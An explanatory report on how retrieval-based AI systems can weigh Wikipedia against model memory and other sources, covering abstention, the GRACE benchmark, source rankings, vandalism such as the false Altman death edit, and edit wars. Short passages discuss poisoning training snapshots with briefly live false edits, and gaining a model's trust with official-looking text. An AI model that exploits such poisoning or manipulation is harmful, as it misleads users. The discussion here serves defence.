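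Writing the threshold into the prompt isn't enough to make a model follow it, at least for small models. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a system that never answers.

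Comparing the probability with the threshold is safer in ordinary software outside the model, but the probability still has to be accurate for the product's own questions. Moon calibrated such a filter on one set of trivia questions and used it on another. At a threshold of 0.75, the filter did worse than offering the model the option to abstain.

### Why no fixed rule is best everywhere

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) applies the same reasoning to conflicts between retrieved text and model memory. Most existing methods settle these conflicts with a rule the designer chooses in advance, such as "always follow the retrieved text". Whether such a rule works depends on one number, π, the share of cases in which the retrieved text's answer is right.

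If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, always following the text scores 2π − 1 on average. Plotted against π, this is a straight line from −1 to +1. Suppose the model's memory is right 60% of the time, whether or not the text is. Always answering from memory then scores 0.2 at every π, a flat line that crosses the first at π = 60%. Given π, the model can answer from memory below that point and follow the text above it. Its score is then flat up to 60% and rises after that, making a convex (upward-bending) curve.

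The general proof has the same structure. Any rule that ignores π has one average score on right texts and another on wrong texts. Changing π only changes the mix of the two, so the rule's overall score is a straight-line function of π. At each π, the best achievable score is the highest of these lines, which makes it a convex function of π. The proof assumes that only π differs between uses of the system, so right texts must look the same in every use, and so must wrong texts.

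Despite this result, a fixed rule can sometimes work well. In the example, always following the text is the better of the two rules at every π above 60%. If every sentence in Wikipedia had a 97% chance of being right, and the system had nothing better than its memory to compare it with, a builder could hard-code that rule and lose nothing. But the chance varies. It may be 99% for a textbook fact about a common drug and 50% for an hour-old edit, so one rule can't suit both.

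The size of a disagreement between two sources does not show which one is right. A method called AdaCAD uses the size of the disagreement to decide how much to rely on retrieved text. It compares the model's predictions for the next word with and without the text, and the more they differ, the further it shifts the answer toward the text. But its measure of difference is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of predictions leaves it unchanged. Similarly, if one source gives 1932 and the other gives 1934, the gap is two years whichever date is right. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds.

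Pham Van and Tran tested this by giving false text to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. AdaCAD's weight averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference well within the margin of error. On 267 questions that the model could answer correctly from memory, a plain reader (the same model with a simple prompt) given false text answered 19.9% wrongly and mostly abstained on the rest, while AdaCAD answered 69.7% wrongly. When the text was right, however, AdaCAD scored best of all the methods. The weight tended to be somewhat higher for false text than for true text, so a large disagreement is a weak reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which side to believe.

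### The GRACE benchmark and the two-voiced method

To measure these effects, Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, a set of questions with supporting facts from Wikidata. Each question comes with four versions of the facts. For the question of who wrote *The Double Helix*, they would be:

- *Clean*: the facts name James Watson, who did write it.
- *Broken*: the fact that names the author is missing.
- *Wrong branch*: a false fact replaces it and names Vladimir Lenin.
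- *Competing*: the facts name both men.

The question and the model's memory stay the same across the four versions, so any difference in score comes from the retrieved facts.

Their own method tries to supply what a fixed rule lacks, which is separate evidence about the model's memory and an explicit value for π. It has four steps:

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the question and the retrieved facts. It does this six times, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and to vary what it guesses.
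2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. Software turns the estimate into a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
3. The model reads the facts and the notes and writes a two-part answer: "According to the provided information, X. As far as I know, Y."
4. A second trained component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It adjusts the candidates that came from the retrieved facts to fit π, and commits to the best one only if its probability is above one half.

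The adjustment in the last step uses Bayes' rule again. The selector learned from data in which π was 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If the operator sets π to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the software multiplies the odds of every answer from the retrieved facts by 27. An answer from those facts at 40% rises to about 95%. With π at 10%, the same answer falls to 18%.

The notes are necessary because models tend to rely on retrieved text over what they learned in training. When the retrieved facts were false, the larger model in the study, Qwen3.5-35B, was right on only 8.2% of the questions it could answer from memory, even though the prompt let it use its own knowledge. With the notes, it was right on 67.0%.

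The table gives Qwen's scores on GRACE, calculated as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The USC baseline samples several answers and picks the most consistent one, and the Astute RAG baseline starts from the model's memory.

| Method | All | Clean | Broken | Wrong branch | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 22.6 | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| USC | 29.4 | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 |
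| Astute RAG | 21.7 | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
| Pham Van and Tran's method | 45.3 | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 |

No baseline did well on both clean and false facts, as the theory predicts. The new method had the highest overall score with both Qwen and Llama (35.0 with Llama, against 27.5 for the best baseline). With Qwen, however, USC beat it in three of the four versions, and the new method's whole advantage over USC came from the questions with a planted false fact and no true one beside it.

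The method's advantage therefore shrinks as retrieved facts become more reliable. In tests with Qwen that mixed true and false versions of facts, it beat the best baseline by 25.8 points when 25% of the facts were true, 21.3 at 50% and 11.4 at 75%. The lead was 3.5 points at 90% and 1.5 at 99%, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. For ordinary facts, Wikipedia is near the reliable end of this range.

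The gains also vanish when the model's memory is unreliable. On a set of questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong from memory 60% of the time, and the method scored 2.0 against 11.4 for the plain reader. The method also does poorly on facts that change. On questions about owners, chief executives and other facts about organizations, it scored 16.1 points lower than the plain reader when the retrieved facts were correct, because it sometimes used an outdated answer from memory instead. Repeating the question doesn't help if a model has learned a mistake thoroughly. In all six runs, the model named John Maynard Smith as the doctoral adviser of the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose adviser was Niko Tinbergen.

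The notes, which supplied evidence about the particular case, contributed more to the overall score than the choice of prior did, despite the paper's subtitle, "Knowledge Conflicts Need a Prior, Not a Rule". Removing the notes lowered Qwen's score by 21.7 points, while any prior π between 10% and 50% gave nearly the same result on the full benchmark.

### Setting the prior for an encyclopedia

The operator chooses π in this method. As rules of thumb, Pham Van and Tran suggest 25% for unverified text, 50% for mostly reliable text and at least 90% for a curated collection. They leave estimating π from unlabeled questions to future work.

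A builder who uses Wikipedia can get a better estimate by collecting a few hundred real conflicts and having people establish which side was right in each. If one side was right in about 80% of 200 conflicts, that figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Fresh edits, old sourced sentences and changing facts should each have their own sample. The measured share already includes the effect of the disagreement, so it replaces the calculation at the start. Using it as *a* in the formula would count the disagreement twice.

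How much an error in the prior matters depends on how confident the system must be before it answers. If the article disagrees with a newspaper that is right 80% of the time, the article's probability of being right stays above one half as long as its prior is above 83%. With a threshold of one half, a builder can therefore ignore whether the prior is 95% or 97%. With a threshold of 80%, the difference matters, because a prior of 95% gives a probability of 79% and the system abstains, while a prior of 97% gives 87% and the system answers.

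Larger errors hurt performance. If the article is right only 80% of the time, each side has a 44% chance of being right, and the system should abstain. A system that assumes 95% commits to an answer instead and loses about 0.11 points per question on average. Pham Van and Tran saw a much bigger loss on ClashEval, a benchmark in which 89% of the web passages contained an altered answer. Setting π to 99% instead of 25% lowered Qwen's score there by 32 points.

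ClashEval is also the best available evidence on whether the method carries over from database facts to prose. The researchers fixed their predictions in advance and ran the test once. With Qwen, the method beat ten of eleven baselines by 13 to 33 points and tied with Astute RAG. With Llama, it beat the plain reader by 11 points but lost by almost 20 to a method that ignores the retrieved text. The selector was trained on database facts, and on prose it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. Lowering π still moved the answers in the right direction, but the probabilities weren't accurate enough to compare with a threshold. An earlier version of the selector had already failed on new types of questions.

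GRACE's false facts are often absurd, and in 15% of the wrong-branch cases the false answer was "George Washington". A model relying on its memory is much less likely to catch subtler errors, such as Wikipedia's off-by-one dates. Nobody has tested the method on naturally occurring Wikipedia errors, so a builder would need to retrain the selector on labeled conflicts from Wikipedia before relying on its probabilities.

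Errors are also far rarer in Wikipedia, so a larger share of warnings to users would be false alarms. With the two-part answer, Qwen flagged a conflict for 76.9% of false facts and 12.7% of clean ones. If those rates held for 1,000 statements from Wikipedia, 30 of them false, the system would flag about 23 of the false statements and 123 of the true ones. Only about one warning in six would be justified, and users would soon learn to ignore them. When the system flags a statement, it should therefore run another check, such as opening the cited source, before telling the user anything.

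### The case for a fixed ranking, and the reply

Many builders would rather rank sources once, say with court rulings above newspapers and newspapers above Wikipedia, and always follow the higher one. The outcome is predictable because the order is fixed. An auditor can read the whole ranking on one page and check whether the system followed it, which is much harder with a trained selector. The ranking is also hard to manipulate, because nothing written on a web page can change its rank. Kawada and Kellis show that if a model gives extra trust to text that looks official, anyone who can write such text can gain that trust. Ranking sources by the web address the tool fetched avoids this problem.

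Experiments support some of this. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested multiplying each document's relevance score by a fixed weight for its source type. In a collection of 120 health documents, the share of good results among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The test was small, and labels on the documents made the weak sources easy to identify.

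Models left to judge sources for themselves do poorly. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models numerical questions, told them that a named news outlet gave a different figure, and recorded how far they moved toward it. The models moved further for the more reliable of two outlets only 51% to 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models did no better. Asking models to rate the outlet first helped somewhat, but they often failed to act on their own ratings.

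Models can give a source too much weight even when they are told how accurate it is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved toward a source's answer on four-option questions even when the prompt described the source as right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

These results are a good reason to keep the weighing of sources outside the model, but they don't show that the weights should be the same for every claim. *AuthorityBench* (2026) defines a source's authority as a property of the publisher, independent of what any one document contains. That simplification is reasonable for a newspaper with editors but not for Wikipedia, because anyone can write on a page that carries Wikipedia's rank. A ranking that puts Wikipedia above the newspaper gives the right answer for the ordinary article about the bridge and the wrong one after the fresh edit. Such a ranking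 is easy to game by editing Wikipedia, even though it is hard to game by writing a web page that looks official.

A source's reliability also depends on the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that Drugs.com is more credible on drugs than on films, and *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) treats this dependence as a core limitation of any rating that gives a source one score for all subjects. For example, a company's filing is excellent evidence of its reported revenue but poor evidence that its product is safe.

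Whether a model should rely on a source also depends on what the model already knows. Kawada and Kellis prove that a rule based only on the source can't be best if the source helps the model on some questions and hurts it on others. Suppose a model is right on 60% of history questions by itself, 95% when a source gives it the right answer and 30% when the source gives it a wrong one. It benefits from any source that is right more than 46% of the time. If the figures for drug questions are 90%, 98% and 60%, the source has to be right more than 79% of the time. A source that is right 70% of the time would therefore make the model more accurate on history questions and less accurate on drug questions.

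Lists of trusted sites also have the practical weakness of leaving out most of the web. The system in *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) gives any site not on its list a trust score of zero, and one of its filters keeps only documents that score at least 0.7. A town's website might therefore be excluded, even as a source for the opening date of the town's bridge. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a curated collection lets a service trust its sources but can't cover every question.

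*MIRAGE* (2026) offers a compromise by capping how much a site's rank can affect a claim's score. Moving from the least to the most trusted type of site adds at most 0.35, while the first independent source that supports the claim adds 0.69. Each further source adds less, with 0.41 for the second and 0.29 for the third, so a site's rank can still outweigh the third source.

A fixed ranking is good enough when the details of the case don't reverse the odds. For the ordinary article and the newspaper, the odds are 19 to 4 in the article's favor, or 4.75 to 1. Ranking the article first therefore gives the same choice as Bayes' rule unless the details shift those odds toward the newspaper by a factor of more than 4.75. Most small doubts shift them by less, but the fresh edit shifts them by a factor of 19, because it cuts the article's own odds from 19 to 1 down to even. The system still can't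 use the ranking to decide when to abstain, because a ranking contains no probabilities.

A builder can keep most of the benefits of a ranking by publishing a table of priors for each kind of source and claim, and a short list of checks with how much each one changes the odds. If ordinary software does the multiplication and logs every step, the same inputs always give the same result and an auditor can trace any answer. The checks should use records that a page's author can't easily fake, such as the revision history's timestamps. When the system has only a stored copy and can't run the checks, it has to rely on the table's priors, and it should require a higher probability before committing to an answer about a claim that may have changed recently.

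## Vandalism: recent edits and false claims that are briefly live

A claim that changed recently may be vandalism, which is deliberately disruptive or malicious editing. Volunteers usually revert it quickly, but any person or machine that reads the page before then gets the false text. In August 2026, a malicious edit stayed live for about 42 minutes, which was long enough for Google Search to list a living man as dead.

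### The false death of Sam Altman

At 09:47 UTC on August 12, someone rewrote the English Wikipedia biography of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to say that an assassin had killed him in Seattle that day. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*, which takes its times from the revision history, reports that the edit put the whole page into the past tense. *The correction runs on a different clock*, by the blogger onyxdigital (2026), reports that it also added a death date to the box of facts beside the text. Wikipedia's software flagged the edit as a possible unreferenced addition to a living person's biography but didn't remove it, and a volunteer reverted it at 10:29.

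Sources differ slightly on how long the claim stood. tbreak and onyxdigital give 41 minutes. *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026), a story in the Wikipedia editors' own newspaper, gives 42. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, put the longest of the day's false edits at 43. All three figures fit the same two published timestamps, which leave out the seconds, so the real gap could be anything from just over 41 minutes to just under 43.

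At 12:36, more than two hours after the revert, someone posted a screenshot of Google's knowledge panel for Altman that showed the date of death but still described him as "CEO of OpenAI". Another account put the death date back on Wikipedia at 12:39, and editors removed it within minutes. The screenshot predates that second edit, so the panel had presumably picked up the date from the first. The date was gone from the panel by 20:19, when Android Authority published *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (2026). If the screenshot was taken just before it was posted, the panel stayed wrong for between two and ten hours after Wikipedia's correction. Google publishes no record that would narrow this range.

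The page had 22 edits that day, compared with five earlier in the month. Some of the later ones called Altman a dropout or changed his surname. Kolbe and colleagues report that several accounts that restored the death claim were temporary, the kind Wikipedia assigns to people who edit without registering. Wikipedia then semi-protected the page, limiting edits to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits.

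Google said on X that the false death date "was not a manual change by Google" and that vandalism of public sources can affect what appears in Search. The Wikimedia Foundation said that volunteers had reverted the false edits in 1 to 43 minutes and that editors deal with most vandalism within ten minutes. According to InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026), the Foundation also said the episode showed the volunteer model working in real time. That fairly describes what happened on Wikipedia, but the Foundation's times cover only the page, and most people who saw the false date probably saw it on Google. Google didn't explain why one unreferenced edit was enough to mark a living person as dead.

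The panel came from the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things, which updates automatically from public sources. No chatbot was involved, although OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO*, an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the error to an "AI system". A simple rule in the database software might have prevented the error, but a better language model wouldn't have. An assistant that treats such a panel as a source could still pass the error on, though onyxdigital found no evidence that any language model repeated the hoax after the revert.

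Google had made this mistake before. PhoneArena's *Last weekend Google spread the date that Eminem died* describes an earlier panel that listed Eminem as dead. Google said afterward that it had systems meant to detect such problems. According to IT之家's *维基百科信息遭恶意篡改，谷歌搜索误显示OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼死讯* (2026), Google has also said that its panels draw on hundreds of sources and that it removes some reported errors by hand. Drawing on hundreds of sources doesn't prevent this mistake if the software accepts a death date from any one of them.

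### How editors and software catch vandalism

On English Wikipedia, a program called ClueBot NG examines every edit and often reverts obvious vandalism within seconds. Other language editions have their own bots, and the Wikimedia Foundation is offering them a shared tool called Automoderator, which has replaced one of those bots. These tools leave doubtful cases to people, because a wrong revert discards someone's honest work.

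Automoderator uses a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely other editors are to revert an edit. This is different from the probability that the edit is false, because editors also revert true statements that are badly written or unsourced, and the model may give a low score to a wrong date that is neatly written.

Wikidata needs its own vandalism-detection models because its edits mostly change database entries rather than prose. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) describes one built with 4.8 million Wikidata edits made over 24 months. Edits that only added information had the lowest revert rate, and those that combined several kinds of change were the most likely to contain vandalism. Revert rates varied by language, from 3.7% for Swedish to 19% for English. Swedish may have a low rate because it has fewer vandals or because fewer people are looking for them, so a low revert rate alone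 doesn't show that a language's entries are safer. The Wikimedia Foundation is preparing a risk model for regular use on Wikidata, which would help products that copy facts from the site.

Human patrollers handle much of the vandalism that the software leaves. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public tracker for Wikimedia's technical work, distinguishes fast from slow patrolling. In fast patrolling, editors follow a feed of recent changes or a personal watchlist of pages, often with software that speeds up the job. In slow patrolling, editors find vandalism more by chance, while reading or while looking into a user who has made other suspicious edits. Slow patrolling typically takes days.

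Protection keeps some people from editing a page at all. Another setting, called pending changes, lets new users edit but hides their changes from most readers until an experienced editor accepts them. Either one would probably have made the Altman hoax harder to publish, but Wikipedia leaves most pages open and usually protects a page only after trouble starts.

### How long false text survives

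Good recent figures for vandalism alone are hard to find. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined English Wikipedia's edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by phrases that editors commonly use in edit comments. About 35% of reversions took more than 30 minutes, and about 32% more than an hour. So a reverted edit that survived its first half hour had roughly a 90% chance of surviving the next. The hoax articles that Kumar and colleagues studied followed a similar pattern.

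These percentages cover all reversions, including those of honest mistakes, which are probably harder to spot than vandalism. That would explain how the Foundation can say that editors deal with most vandalism within ten minutes. The study also timed each reversion from the edit just before it, so any vandalism older than that edit survived longer than the study recorded.

*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) has newer data, but only on newcomers. Wikipedia's tag for reverted edits doesn't record who reverted them or when, so the researchers searched the page histories. About 77% of the tagged edits to articles (12,666 of 16,381) were reverted within 48 hours, though the two counts may cover slightly different groups of newcomers. The newcomers themselves had undone 1,375 of those edits, mostly small slips and tests. Many of the other edits were presumably well-meant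 too, but nearly a quarter of the tagged edits seem to have stood for more than two days.

A study's definition of vandalism can exclude edits that took a long time to revert. Wikimedia Phabricator's *What is the efficiency of Automoderator in countering vandalism on wikis?*, a plan for evaluating Automoderator, uses a working definition that covers edits by accounts with fewer than 15 edits, made within 48 hours of the account's first edit and reverted by a different editor within 12 hours. This definition is practical for comparing the same wiki before and after Automoderator is introduced. But a median time to revert calculated from it will leave out everything that lasted longer than 12 hours, so a builder shouldn't use it as the typical life of a false claim. A related plan on Wikimedia Phabricator would count reverts within 1, 8, 24 and 48 hours, which would capture more of the slow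 cases.

Patrollers look for bad edits, so they tend to miss sentences that become wrong without being edited. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* reports a median time of 3.68 years to correct a citation of a retracted paper. A sentence's age is therefore evidence that it isn't vandalism, but not that it is still true.

### Why a snapshot can keep a reverted edit

Wikipedia publishes regular copies of its entire text, and developers who train models on Wikipedia generally use these copies rather than live pages. A copy that captured Altman's page at 10:00 on August 12 would have included the false assassination claim. The revert at 10:29, 42 minutes after the claim appeared, would have fixed the live page but not the copy, and a developer who used that copy a year later would still be training a model on the claim.

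If one copy is made each month at a random time, a claim that is live for 42 minutes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in it. A model that did train on the claim would also train on many other texts in which Altman is alive. A false sentence about an obscure person is more worrying, since it might be the only text about that person.

False claims also remained in copies of Wikipedia after Wikipedia had corrected them. In 2005, a false biography linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations stayed on Wikipedia from May to September. According to onyxdigital's retelling of Seigenthaler's account, the text remained on Answers.com and Reference.com for three weeks after Wikipedia had fixed it.

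Carlini and colleagues propose holding each edit back for a while before it enters a snapshot, and dropping it if trusted editors revert it in the meantime. This removes short-lived vandalism but does much less about long-lived errors. Suppose 90 false edits last ten minutes each and another ten last ten days each. The ten long ones account for over 99% of the total time that false text is live, so nearly all the false passages in a copy made at a random moment would come from them. A 48-hour delay would exclude all 90 short ones but cut the expected number of false passages in the copy by only about a fifth. The delay does more against deliberate tampering, which the researchers designed it to counter.

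A two-day delay hardly matters for a training snapshot, which will be months old before anyone uses the model, but it does matter for a search index, because people use it to find out what happened this morning.

### Checks on a recent edit

Imagine that an assistant opened Altman's page at 10:00 that morning. It had several ways to discover that something was wrong.

A system has to look up when the sentence itself appeared, because the page's "last edited" date might refer to a comma somewhere else. The death claim was 13 minutes old. Age alone can mislead on a rarely edited page, where a sentence may be a month old without any editor having read it. *HelloFresh* (2024), a test of language models built partly from Wikipedia edits, counts edits instead. It treats a change as accepted only if the paragraph stays the same through a certain number of unrelated edits to the article, with a higher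 number for longer articles. This also catches claims that an editor removes by rewriting the paragraph instead of reverting the change. The check requires fetching and comparing many revisions, and true news that was just added fails it just as a hoax does.

The revision history can also show that a page was not vandalized. After the Altman hoax, there were reports that vandals had added a false claim of death to a second AI executive's biography the next day. onyxdigital read six months of that page's edits, found no such change, and traced the story to one outlet's headline, which had grouped the two men together.

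The system can compare the current article with its last stable version, meaning the most recent one that stood for, say, two days, and see which facts have changed. In this case the comparison would have shown a new death date and every "is" changed to "was". If the user asks about something else, such as where Altman grew up, the system can answer just as well from the older version. If the user asks about a changed fact, the system can fall back on the older version, but it will be out of date if the news is real. Some pages have no stable version because editors keep fighting over a passage, and the system should treat those disputes differently from vandalism.

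An AI system can look up the age, edit count and past warnings of an editor's account in one or two requests. This record should affect how likely the system considers vandalism to be, but it shouldn't settle the question, because a new account can be the first to add true news and a patient vandal can use an old one.

A risk score, where one is available, condenses evidence from many past reverts into one number. A builder would need to set the threshold separately for each language and accept some false alarms. If the scoring model already uses the editor's record, the system shouldn't count it again.

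For a few high-stakes facts, including deaths, criminal accusations and drug doses, the system should look for confirmation outside Wikipedia before it repeats a recent change. onyxdigital recommends this for every death date, and also recommends that software refuse to show a death beside a current job. The second rule would have stopped the Altman panel, but it would also delay some true reports, since the date of death and the job title may not update at the same time. When the two conflict, it is probably better for the software to search for confirmation than to block the report outright.

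Searching for a second source takes extra time, and one may not appear for days if the person is little known. The second source also has to be independent, because counting pages can make a false story look well supported. According to onyxdigital, DuckDuckGo's AI answer tool generated the false claim in June 2026 that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. It had combined a Reddit hoax, a made-up local news site and a real report of someone else's death from rabies in Ohio.

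The system can use a waiting period, ignoring a new claim until it has stood for a set time. An hour would have been long enough to catch the first Altman edit, but not the false report of the comedian Sinbad's death in 2007, which lasted about 72 minutes on Wikipedia and became international news. Once a newspaper repeats a false claim, editors can cite the newspaper to restore the claim after it has been reverted. A longer wait catches more hoaxes but also delays more true news. The delay matters less if it applies only to Wikipedia's text, because the system can still accept the same claim from a solid news report immediately.

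Running every check on every sentence would be slow and would burden Wikipedia's servers. The system should check a passage's age first. A sentence that has stood for a year on a busy page is very unlikely to be fresh vandalism, so the system can skip the other checks.

### A death report, worked through

Suppose, for illustration, that a public figure's biography gets one death hoax a year and the person has a 0.25% chance of dying in any given year. At those rates, there are 400 hoaxes for every real death. If each hoax and each real death leads to one edit, the odds are 400 to 1 against a new death edit being true without other evidence. The 97% to 99% prior for ordinary facts doesn't apply to such an edit, because most of those facts have been on the page for a long time and vandals have no particular interest in them.

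Now suppose a news outlet independently reports the death. Say it would report a real death within an hour 80% of the time, and would wrongly report this one 0.05% of the time if the person were alive. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.0005, or 1,600. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 400 by 1,600 gives odds of 4 to 1 that the person has died, a probability of 80%.

Each row of the table starts from the fresh edit and adds the evidence in the first column. The row for the edit's survival uses the 32% from Carlini and colleagues and the assumption that a true edit always survives.

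| Evidence added to the fresh edit | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the person has died |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 400 to 1 against |
| The edit is still there after an hour | about 3.1 | 128 to 1 against |
| The outlet has reported nothing after an hour | about 0.2 | 2,000 to 1 against |
| The outlet reports the death | 1,600 | 4 to 1 in favor |
| The outlet reports it and the edit is still there after an hour | 5,000 | 12.5 to 1 in favor |

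An edit staying up is much weaker evidence than an independent report. Editors watch a famous person's page closely, so perhaps only one death hoax in 100 would last an hour there. Even so, the odds would be 4 to 1 that a death claim that lasted the hour was false. The lack of a report from the outlet is also evidence against the claim, but a system will miss it if it searches only for pages that mention a death.

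The ratio of 1,600 assumes that the outlet does its own reporting. If it sometimes copies Wikipedia and would repeat this hoax one time in 100, the ratio falls to 80, and the odds are 5 to 1 against the death being real even with the published report. The last row of the table has a similar weakness, because a hoax that stays up for an hour has more time to mislead a reporter.

Different base rates can also reverse the answer. If someone aged 95 has a 25% yearly chance of death and is the subject of one death hoax every ten years, a new edit reporting their death is 2.5 times as likely to be true as false, without any other evidence. A builder who hard-codes "distrust all new death dates" will be wrong about many very old people, though checking a second source is still worth the few seconds it takes.

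Wrongly telling people that someone has died is bad enough that the system should be at least 90% confident before stating it as fact. If it is only 80% confident because it has just one report, it should name the outlet and attribute the death to it. If it has only the recent Wikipedia edit, it shouldn't mention a death to someone who asks who runs OpenAI. If the user asks directly whether Altman has died, it can say that it found no reliable report of his death and that someone recently added the claim to Wikipedia without a source.

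At these rates, a one-hour wait would delay true news by an average of nine seconds per person per year (0.25% of an hour) and would block a 42-minute hoax. This comparison slightly overstates the case for waiting, because a real death brings far more people to the page than a hoax does.

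## Edit wars: telling a dispute from an error, and reporting it

A waiting period works against a death hoax because editors agree that the claim is false and will remove it. Waiting helps much less in an edit war, where editors repeatedly undo one another's changes to the same passage. Both sides may be sincere and have sources. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, slanted edits and other good-faith changes don't count as vandalism, and an editor who keeps restoring a preferred version is edit warring even if that version is right.

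The version of a disputed sentence that an AI system reads can therefore depend on who edited last. Suppose one side's version is up 60% of the time because that side has more editors. If it would be up that often whether or not it was true, finding it on the page is no evidence either way, and the usual prior for ordinary facts doesn't apply.

An edit war can break out over a question that already has an answer. In February 2017, editors spent more than two days changing the gender listed for the cartoon cat Garfield, after a podcaster made a claim based on an interview with the strip's creator. Several of the strips show that Garfield is male, and the creator later confirmed it. Editors also fought for a long time over whether to call a Polish city Gdańsk or Danzig. Both names are correct for different periods, and editors eventually voted to use each for its own period. So a system has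 to check whether editors are fighting over a sentence and, separately, whether the question has an answer.

### Measuring an edit war from reverts

A simple count of reverts includes both edit wars and repairs of vandalism. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, built a measure that mostly separates the two. They searched the full history of every English article up to January 2010 for versions that exactly matched an earlier one, which meant somebody had reverted the changes in between. They then kept only mutual reverts, where two editors had each reverted the other.

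Each pair of editors gets a weight, which is the smaller of their two edit counts on that article. The controversy score is

*M* = *E* × Σ min(*N*ᵈ, *N*ʳ),

where *N*ᵈ is the number of edits by the reverted editor, *N*ʳ is the number by the editor who reverted them, and *E* is the number of editors involved in mutual reverts. The sum leaves out the pair with the largest weight, so a private feud between two people scores zero.

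Say Ana has made 600 edits to an article, Ben 400, Chloe 250 and Dev 150. Ana has traded reverts with Ben and with Chloe, and Ben has traded them with Dev. Each pair's weight is the smaller of its two edit counts, so the weights are 400, 250 and 150. Dropping the largest leaves 250 + 150 = 400, and multiplying that by the number of editors, four, gives an *M* of 1,600. A vandal who made two edits before an administrator stepped in would add a weight of only 2. After comparing the scores with human judgments, the researchers counted an article as controversial if *M* was above 1,000.

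Less than 1% of articles passed that mark, about 12,000 of 3.2 million, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. Most of the controversial articles either settled down after one period of conflict or never settled. A smaller group alternated repeatedly between edit wars and calm. In many articles, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the score. The exceptions were the never-ending wars, where new editors kept replacing the old ones.

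The researchers also read talk pages and found that debates usually ended because somebody intervened, people were exhausted, or one side outnumbered the other, and rarely on the merits. Stability after a long edit war is therefore good evidence that the editors stopped fighting, but weaker evidence that the right side won.

*M* has drawbacks for a system answering a question today. It almost never goes down, so an article that settled in 2008 keeps its high score, and it covers the whole article when the user may be asking about one sentence. A system can also check whether established editors have recently reverted each other's edits to that sentence. Talk pages help identify disputes on English Wikipedia, where their length correlates moderately with *M* (0.54), but Hungarian editors mostly fought in the article itself.

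A page may also be quiet because it has few editors. *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon* (Baker and Al Sawadi, 2026) compared 40 English articles on stable topics with 40 on controversial ones, using edits from 2021 to early 2025. The controversial articles had more reverts, as expected from how the researchers chose them, and more arguments about sources. A sample of 20 Arabic articles had fewer reverts and less debate than the English ones. A system that finds a dispute in English shouldn't use a calm article in another language to settle it, especially on a subject like the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both Korea and Japan claim.

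### How Wikipedia handles an edit war

Wikipedia's main limit on edit warring is the three-revert rule, which bars an editor from making more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. Breaking the rule often leads to a block of at least a day. Reverts of obvious vandalism are exempt, and so is the removal of poorly sourced contentious claims about living people. No software enforces the rule. Editors can also fight slowly, with one revert a day for weeks, so a system that looks only for bursts of reverts will miss some edit wars.

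Editors are supposed to take the argument to the talk page. If that fails, they can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion or open a request for comment, which invites the wider community to discuss a specific question. An uninvolved editor usually closes the discussion with a summary of what people agreed. Administrators can also protect the page. According to *Thirty days, five hundred edits* (2026), an article by the consultancy Notabilias, administrators use semi-protection mostly for routine vandalism, full protection for live edit wars between established accounts, and extended confirmed protection for contentious topics. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) describes a contentious topic as one with so much disruptive editing that administrators may impose extra restrictions. One such restriction is a limit of one revert a day.

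The Arbitration Committee, a panel that editors elect, handles the worst cases. It can ban people or restrict what they edit, but it doesn't decide what an article should say. Full protection doesn't settle that either, since it freezes whichever version is up at the time. The summary of a closed request for comment is the most useful result of this process for an AI system, because it often includes the best arguments and sources on each side.

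### Signs in the page's records

| What the system finds | What it suggests | What to answer from |
|---|---|---|
| Established editors have begun reverting each other over a sentence that stood for months, and there is no relevant news | A new fight over an old claim | The older stable version, once its source checks out |
| The same, but a recent event may have changed the facts | The stable version may be out of date | Outside sources published since the event |
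| One account keeps adding an unsourced claim and several established editors keep removing it | Vandalism or a fringe claim | The version without the claim |
| A "disputed" tag or an open request for comment | Editors haven't agreed | Outside sources; if they disagree too, both positions with attribution |
| A closed request for comment | Editors agreed on a wording | The sources behind that wording |
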